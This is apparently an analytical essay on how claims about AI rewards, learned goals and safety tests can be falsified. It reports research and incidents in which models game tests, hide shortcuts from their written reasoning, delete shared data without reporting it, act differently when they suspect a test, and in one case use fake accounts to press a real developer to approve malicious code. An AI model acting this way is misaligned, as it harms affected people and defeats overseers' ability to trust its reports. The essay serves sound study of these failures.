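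Like the claim that people always maximise something, the hypothesis becomes possible to refute when it is made more precise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) considers only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the agent's current situation and what it does there, but not on what it did earlier. The paper identifies simple goals that no such reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do.

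A robot that passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each is enough to show why. Suppose we want it to turn the same way in both rooms and don't care which way. Let the reward be a for turning left in the first room and b for turning right there, and c and d for turning left and right in the second room. Then a + c and b + d must both be greater than a + d and b + c. But

$$(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c),$$

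so this is impossible whatever the four numbers are.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a goal or reports that none exists. They ran it on random goals in small artificial worlds, most with four situations and three actions, and in nearly all their tests some of the goals had no suitable reward. They also proved that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several worlds without having one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which world a system will operate in may therefore be unable to write the right reward, even if each possible world has one.

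A defender of the reward hypothesis can drop the restriction to Markov rewards. If the robot remembers its first turn, we can simply reward it for turning the same way again. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis requires with and without the restriction. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between lotteries over histories, and state five conditions:

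1. For any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.
2. The ranking has no cycles.
3. If A ranks above B, then a lottery between A and some third option C ranks above the same lottery between B and C.
4. If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but may not reverse it.

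They proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions. The robot's goal breaks the fifth. In the second room, turning left is better than turning right if the robot turned left first, but worse if it turned right first, so the first turn reverses the ranking. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough, but computing such a reward may take more memory than any real agent or designer has.

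Some sensible-looking goals break other conditions. For example, a taxi company might want trips to be as fast as possible while averaging no more than 10 accidents per million trips.

| Way of driving | Minutes per trip | Accidents per million trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 14 |
| C | 40 | 2 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it already uses C for half of its trips, it prefers B for the other half. B and C together average 8 accidents and 30 minutes, while A and C average 6 accidents and 35 minutes. This reversal violates the third condition. If each way of driving had a single score and A's were higher than B's, A would also be the better choice for half of the trips.

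The first condition is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis leaves no room for goals involving values that can't be compared, which may include justice and mercy. Researchers can get around some of these limits by using several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of fixed rules of behaviour. For the robot, two are enough. One gives +1 for turning left in the first room and −1 for turning left in the second, and the other gives the opposite. If we require both totals to be at least zero, only a robot that turns the same way in both rooms passes.

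The reward hypothesis is therefore true for Markov rewards if it covers only goals that meet the five conditions, but not if it covers every goal anyone could describe. It is still unclear whether the goals people have for AI systems meet those conditions. Psychologists have shown that people often choose inconsistently, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That distinction is fair, but it makes the conditions hard to test, since any inconsistent choice could be a mistake in pursuing a consistent goal.

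In practice, when a trained system goes wrong, the most likely cause is seldom that its goal was hard to express as a reward. A reward for winning a boat race or writing a working program is easy to state, yet systems trained for such goals still go wrong.

### Rewards that miss the goal

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In a 2016 case, designers rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for collecting power-ups, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of following the course. This shows that the reward did not match the intended goal, but it does not refute the claim that agents learn to do what they are rewarded for, because the agent did what the reward measured.

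Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this could happen. They compared the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a *proxy*, the reward the designers use in training. The proxy is *hackable* if one way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable. It ignores the kitchen, but one set of rooms never scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

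That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with a probability of one in ten and otherwise does nothing. Its expected score is 0.1, which beats the score of 0 for always cleaning the kitchen, although the owner would much rather have a clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards ranks all behaviour equally. Considering only behaviour that scores close to the maximum does not help. If the agent has only a finite list of possible behaviours, some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but designers may not know which one.

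The theorem refutes a very strong form of the specification claim, that a higher score never means a worse result. It doesn't show that training will produce worse results. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it includes behaviour that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, and that possibility would make its reward hackable without making the reward dangerous.

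*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to the agent's starting behaviour. The proxy must agree reasonably well with the true reward for that behaviour, and hacking occurs only if the optimised agent earns less true reward than it did at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

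Whether an experiment counts against a reward can depend on how reward hacking is defined. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded it only for putting its answers in the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. If hacking means that the model became less accurate than it was before training, there was none. But anyone who took the rising reward as a measure of how well the model read charts would have been badly misled.

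### What a training record cannot show

Developers usually watch the reward rise during training, but this cannot test the specification claim. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why for models trained with an automatic checker, or verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 of a model's 100 answers. All 90 may be correct, or 30 of them may be wrong answers that the verifier failed to catch. The model receives the same rewards in both cases and training changes it in the same way, so the training records are identical. More careful logging would not help, because the verifier's judgements are the only information about correctness in the record.

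Because of the specification claim's position in the theory, nothing in the training record can falsify it. It can be falsified once someone checks the answers in another way. *Countdown-Code* describes a small environment built for this purpose, in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that tests its answer. Researchers can then compare whether an answer passes the test with whether it is mathematically correct. The paper also reports that models can learn to cheat before any training by reward, even when only 1 per cent of the worked examples they first imitate contain cheating. In that case, neither the reward nor the way the model learned from it was the original cause of the cheating.

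Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model includes a case in which the measure improved while the behaviour got worse. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer. In one training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

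| | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 per cent |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

If shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the features that suggest them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who looked for shortcuts only by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

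The run was small and not part of any production model, but it could be compared with a similar run in which the scoring procedure could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts but had in effect penalised talking about them, so the specification claim was false. The result supported the learning claim, since the model changed in the way the penalty favoured.

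### The agent that went right

A different kind of failure can occur even when the reward is correct. The classic example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended.

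In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on.

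"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the researchers could not have told from scores on those levels which one the agent had learned. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. The reward had not changed, so a wrong reward cannot explain the original failure.

The researchers also tested their own description of the learned goal. Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent might have been heading for the wall. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different things, so speaking of a single learned goal may be a simplification.

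Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by how well the system scores on its training reward. A system that hacks a wrong reward behaves badly but scores well, while a system that has learned the wrong goal scores badly. In CoinRun, for example, the agent that ran past the coin received no points.

The rule works less well when nobody has decided what the reward should be in the new situation. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape. The reward had never distinguished the two, so we could just as well say that the designers had not finished specifying the goal.

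Later researchers confirmed the CoinRun result and found more ways to prevent it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins in only the rightmost fifth. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin always at the right, but came to go for the coin after it continued learning in the new levels without any reward information. The claim that a system trained on a correct reward will always pursue what the reward measures is false. All these experiments are consistent with the narrower claim that it will do so if the training situations are varied enough to rule out the alternatives.

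### Correct answers and bad habits

An experiment from 2025 puts pressure on that version too. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes how researchers made a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a program that treated the wrong case as a special exception, which counted as cheating. The experiment had four steps:

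1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. With this instruction, it cheated on 28 per cent of the problems.
2. They collected several answers to each problem, threw away every answer that cheated, and checked the remainder by hand. This left 146 honest answers.
3. They trained the model on these answers but removed the instruction to cheat, as if it had given the answers without being told to.
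4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the model cheated less often than before, as expected from training on honest answers.

The likely explanation is that training on the whole text, including the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, strengthened its habit of thinking about how to pass the tests. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, even though the programs that followed were honest.

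The result has limits. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already cheated a lot, and training on the same material made them cheat less, though still more than training with the instruction left in did. The researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. They also trained the model to imitate selected answers, which is simpler than training by reward. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

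One could also blame the labels, which were perfect for the final answers but didn't cover the reasoning. If the intended goal included not looking for ways to cheat, the specification claim was false. A developer who accepts this diagnosis might grade the reasoning as well, but Google's accidental penalty shows how that can go wrong.

Other experiments suggest that what a model learns from a reward depends on the instructions it receives during training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat the automatic tests. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated situations, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not behave badly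 in other ways. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Azarbal, who worked on the experiment with honest answers, has since helped develop a method that reverses it. The researchers generate answers with instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then train the model on those answers with more permissive instructions. The aim is for the model to behave well even when its instructions allow bad behaviour.

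### Cheating by current models

Tests of current models confirm that cheating is common but seldom show why it happens. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios:

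| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 per cent |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

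Some models in these figures rarely cheat, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of training by reward. The figures don't show why the models differ. OpenAI may have used rewards with fewer loopholes, more varied training tasks, or different instructions during training. To apply Langosco and colleagues' rule, we would need to know how the training reward would have scored the agent that deleted the file, and only the developer can find that out. A high score would suggest that the reward was wrong, while a low score would suggest that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

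The models may cheat simply because nobody has told them not to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of this in which 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, making 1,518 attempts in all. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Missing instructions therefore explain much of the cheating, but not all of it. The large drop also makes it hard to believe that these models have a fixed goal of passing by any means.

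### Finding the false claim

The failures look alike from outside, because in each case a system does something its designers did not want. They differ in which claim is the best suspect and in what would confirm the suspicion:

| Failure | Claim blamed | Claim spared | Test that could separate them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward makes the robot turn the same way in both rooms | Expression, for Markov rewards | Learning, since nobody trained anything | Let the reward depend on the robot's first turn |
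| The chart model improves its format but hardly its accuracy | Specification | Learning | Reward correct answers and see whether accuracy keeps pace |
| The Gemini model stops mentioning its shortcuts | Specification | Learning | Hide the reasoning from the scoring procedure |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Learning | Specification | Move the coin in some training levels and keep the reward |
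| A model trained on honest answers cheats more | Learning | Specification, for the final answers | Train on the same answers without the reasoning |
| Current agents cheat on ordinary tasks | Unclear | None for certain | Train matching models with and without a loophole |

Researchers have already run the tests for the chart model, the Gemini model and the CoinRun agent. For the chart model, rewards that depended on the answer produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward as the reward for format alone.

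The test in the last row needs two models that differ only in whether cheating earns reward during training. *Steering RL Training* uses such a pair as the standard for judging ways to prevent cheating. If only the model with the loophole later cheats elsewhere, the reward is the cause. If both cheat equally, the cause is something they share, such as the text they learned from before reinforcement learning.

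### Two views of what reward does

Many researchers respond to these failures by trying to improve the reward. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, is an early statement of the optimism behind this approach. It proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This hypothesis concerns where abilities come from and does not imply that a system will have the goals its designers want. But if training on a reward produces a system that maximises it, designers can give the system the intended goal by specifying the right reward.

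Some recent evidence supports this view. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that produced them. When the reward checked every step exactly, the model's score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Weaker checkers worked less well. One tested only whether the cited features were enough to produce the decision, and the model learned to satisfy it by citing unnecessary features, in one explanation listing eight when only three mattered.

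However, improving the reward has not always been enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used one scoring model to represent the true goal and trained other models to reproduce its preferences. It then used those trained models to pick the best of several answers. Picking from more answers could lower the chosen answer's score on the first model. This happened more when the trained models had learned from faulty labels or few examples, but it sometimes happened with faultless labels too.

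Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" rejected the picture behind this approach. In a comment on the experiment with honest answers, Turner quotes the essay's central claim: "What reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it". On this view, reward shapes a system as a chisel shapes a statue, and the system need not have reward as its goal. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, although few people try to have as many as possible. Designers should therefore ask which computations a reward strengthens, as well as which outcomes it favours.

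Turner suggested before the experiment that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, and counts the result as a success for this view, while admitting that the prediction was not very specific. Other commenters replied that researchers had worried about systems scoring well for the wrong reasons long before 2022. One added that training on a passage of reasoning makes a model more likely to write such passages, but may not strengthen the process inside the model that originally produced them. The experiment is evidence mainly that the model becomes more likely to write such passages.

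Each view is compatible with almost any result if its defenders state it vaguely enough. The claim that some reward would have worked is as hard to refute as the claim that every substance has a solvent. The claim that the training must have reinforced the wrong computation also fits every failure if nobody has to identify the computation beforehand. To test either view, we need a specific version of it.

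A testable version of the view that better rewards will suffice might say that a system will pursue the intended goal if the reward judges everything in training as the designers would and the training situations are as varied as those in which people will use the system. CoinRun does not contradict this, because the coin never moved in training. The experiment with honest answers comes closer to contradicting it, because the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. If researchers repeated that experiment using training by reward, with a reward that also judged the reasoning correctly, and the model still cheated more, the result would count heavily against this version.

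If Turner is right, the reasoning a model uses to reach a rewarded answer affects how it later behaves. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on identical honest answers, one with reasoning that considers cheating and one with reasoning that doesn't. If both copies then cheated equally often, that would count against Turner's view. It would also count against his view if the difference disappeared with longer training, since the reward would then have determined the final behaviour regardless of the habits the model picked up along the way. One commenter predicted something similar, that a model trained for long enough on honest answers would cheat less than it had at the start.

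## Assumptions behind tests of an AI system's aims

A high reward in training does not show which goal a system has learned, so developers also test the finished system. They give it a chance to do something its designers would not want, such as reading private files, and watch what it does. Such a test can reveal bad behaviour that does not appear in the training record. But to infer the system's aims, the testers must assume that it acts in the test as it would elsewhere.

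### Two deductions that share a premise

Suppose a model has the job of tidying a company's files, and the testers leave a folder of private letters where it can open them. Someone who trusts the model reasons like this:

- Core: The model has the intended aims, which include leaving private letters alone.
- A1: It can tell that these letters are private.
- A2: It acts in the test as it would in ordinary use.
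- O: So it leaves the letters unopened.

Someone who distrusts the model starts from a different core but also needs A2:

- Core: The model has a hidden bad aim, and the letters would help it achieve that aim.
- A3: It sees that they would help and thinks the risk of getting caught is worth taking.
- A2: It acts in the test as it would in ordinary use.
- O: So it opens the letters.

Each core can survive the result that contradicts its prediction:

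| Result | "It has the intended aims" | "It has a hidden bad aim" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model opens the letters | Survives if the model took the letters for props | Predicted, but not proved, since a careless model might open them too |
| The model leaves them alone | Predicted, but not proved | Survives if the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it |

Both defences reject A2 but replace it with opposite claims. A defender of the model says it behaves worse in tests than elsewhere, and a critic says it behaves better. Testers can look for either difference, so the logical form of the two cores does not make them immune to falsification. They are immune by position as long as nobody knows how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

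### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

That figure does not show that A2 is false, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates *evaluation awareness*, recognising a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same way whether or not one believes it is a test. A2 requires only invariance. Anthropic also asks for invariance in its written principles for its models, which allow a model to point out that it may be in a test but advise it to act as if the consequences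 may be real.

Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to A2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Anthropic models.

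cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. The objection seems right. A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might take a risk because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

To find out, testers could compare the cases in which the model suspected a test with those in which it did not. But if the model suspected a test 96 per cent of the time, only about 40 cases in 1,000 would be free of suspicion. If it misbehaved in 1 per cent of such cases, the testers should expect less than one example. The 40 cases would probably also differ from the others in ways that matter, such as by involving simpler tasks.

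It also matters how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 96 per cent of its everyday work, suspicion could not explain much of a difference between its behaviour there and in tests. A2 is doubtful only if the model can tell tests from everyday work fairly well and acts on the difference.

### Real people whom a model took for simulated ones

In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, made the opposite mistake and took real people for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's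 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

A defender of the model's aims can reply that it thought the developer was simulated, so its behaviour does not show how it would treat real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this reply by repeating the task in a simulated copy of the original test. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

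This counts heavily against the excuse, because the researchers tested the replacement for A2 separately instead of accepting the model's reasoning. The result is not conclusive, since a model's answer to a direct question may be more careful than its reasoning in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

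The same excuse is stronger in some other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, which was false because someone had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

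Later models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Improved training or greater awareness of being tested would explain the change. This disagreement fits the bottom row of the table above, since the two organisations weigh A2 differently after the same result.

### A low risk, but for which reason?

Developers rely on more than one test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a chain of claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on bad aims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad aims, an examination of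 how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

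The doubt about the methods matters more than the agreement about the risk. A reassuring result supports the claim that risk is low only if a higher risk would probably have produced a different result, as physicists discovered when they looked for evidence of parity conservation. A verdict based on the models' limited abilities is no longer valid once those abilities grow. It also depends on the auxiliary assumption that the models did not hold back when testers measured their abilities.

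The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but made no redactions.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and these measurements share assumptions. If a shared assumption is false, many results can be misleading at once, so adding more tests helps less than it might seem to.

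Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a tester gives a 30 per cent probability to a hidden bad aim. A model with the intended aims always passes, and a model with the bad aim passes each test independently with a probability of one half. Five passes then reduce the probability of the bad aim to about 1.3 per cent. Now suppose there is one chance in five that a model with the bad aim would recognise every test and pass them all. Five passes then reduce the probability only to about 9 per cent, and further passes can never bring it below 7.9 per cent. To get lower, the tester needs evidence that bears on A2 itself.

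### Are predictions of doom unfalsifiable?

If a dangerous system would pass every test, critics can reasonably ask what evidence could show that a system is safe. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Later that year Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI systems, objected in an essay called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" that the book relies on analogies and parables instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no predictions that today's systems could contradict.

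The book's conclusion is falsifiable in principle. It would be false if someone built such a system and people were still living alongside it a century later. But people would have to take the risk to make that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as part of the danger, because engineers can practise on systems too weak to take over, but their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Having only one chance may be a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the methods will fail.

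To find earlier evidence, we need the premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, set them out in a December 2025 talk:

1. AI systems built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such systems want most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
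3. A superintelligent system of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if we build superintelligence with such techniques, the result will be a world that people would consider almost worthless.

The first premise is about current techniques, so today's systems are evidence about it. Carlsmith mentions several points against it. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human concepts such as goodness can shape their motives, whereas evolution could not give early animals the concept of having descendants. Researchers also find recognisable concepts inside models, and training reasonable assistants has not been very hard. He still finds the premise plausible, because machine learning produces odd behaviour and these systems are built so differently from people.

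Carlsmith thinks the larger gap comes after the first premise. An image classifier can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and yet be reliable on ordinary photographs. Alien drives likewise imply that a system will behave strangely in some situations, but not that it will do so in the situations that matter most, or that the strange behaviour will include seizing power. A system that follows instructions and lets people correct it does not need perfect values. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligent system would eventually meet almost every kind of situation, with great power in each. Carlsmith replies that nobody should build a system with unlimited power, and that the aim should be safe systems that help people handle the next step.

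### Learning from failures and successes

Carlsmith also accuses some people of learning from evidence in only one direction. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed many users with its strange behaviour. People who then became more worried about alignment should have become less worried when later chatbots did not behave like Sydney. Instead, he says, "they don't want to update on successes".

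Bayes' rule supports him. If seeing strange behaviour would make a hidden bad aim more probable, then not seeing it must make that aim less probable. But the two changes need not be the same size. Suppose again that a researcher gives the bad aim a probability of 30 per cent, and that tests produce hostile outbursts in 5 per cent of models with such an aim and 0.5 per cent of models without it. An outburst raises the probability to 81 per cent, while a test without one lowers it only to 29 per cent. A worried researcher can therefore reasonably treat one failure as strong evidence and one success as almost none. She cannot reasonably dismiss a long series of successes unless she thinks they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

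The rule also limits what she can say about a model that is good at hiding its aims. If such a model passes 99 per cent of tests and a well-meaning model passes 90 per cent, a pass raises the probability of hidden aims only from 30 to 32 per cent. A failure lowers it to about 4 per cent, because a careful deceiver would rarely make such a crude mistake. The failure may be good evidence of another fault, such as recklessness, but it can't support the theory that the model is a careful deceiver if a pass would have supported that theory too.

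Some people who worry about alignment do learn from successes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about future systems. These views are consistent provided he expects the hard problems to appear only in more capable systems and can describe what their absence would look like. The incidents of 2026 should have made people who shared his good opinion of current models somewhat less confident in it.

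The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to people who claim that AI systems are safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. An optimist who blames every failure on an unrealistic test protects an assumption in the same way as a pessimist who attributes every success to deception. In its essay, Mechanize rightly asks pessimists for predictions about systems that people can study now, but optimists should make such predictions too.

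### Reading the network instead

Testers would depend less on A2 if they could tell from a model's internals whether it classifies a situation as a test. The need is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from the long-term goal of fully reverse-engineering networks to work that helps with safety now.

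Any such reading relies on an assumption about where a network represents concepts. A language model contains many *neurons*, units that each calculate one number from their inputs. When that number is far from zero, the neuron "fires" and adds a fixed pattern of values, scaled by the number, to the model's running calculation. The simplest plan would be to find out what each neuron means, but for years most researchers thought this hopeless because they assumed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

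In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an influential explanation called *superposition*. They trained tiny networks to pass many features through a smaller number of internal values. If the features rarely occurred together, the networks let them overlap, and so stored more features than they had values.

With five features and two values, for example, a network can represent the features as five arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, so that neither value stands for a single feature. To read how strongly a feature is present, the network measures how far the current state points along that feature's arrow. If only one feature is present, the reading is 1 for that feature, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two. The network can then identify the feature by ignoring everything up to 0.31. But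 if two features 144 degrees apart occur together, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. The scheme works only because such combinations are rare.

These experiments showed that networks can store concepts this way, but not that large language models do. The idea nevertheless became a standard premise. Turner, Wu and Batson still started from it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Researchers who accepted this premise usually trained a second network to separate the mixed concepts and studied that network instead of the original neurons.

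### The challenge to the mixed-neuron assumption

Cammarata, who helped to produce some of the original evidence, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, that researchers misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. The last layer of the same image network had seemed to consist almost entirely of arbitrary mixtures. When Cammarata improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

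Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90 per cent of these cases had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and nobody yet understood the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

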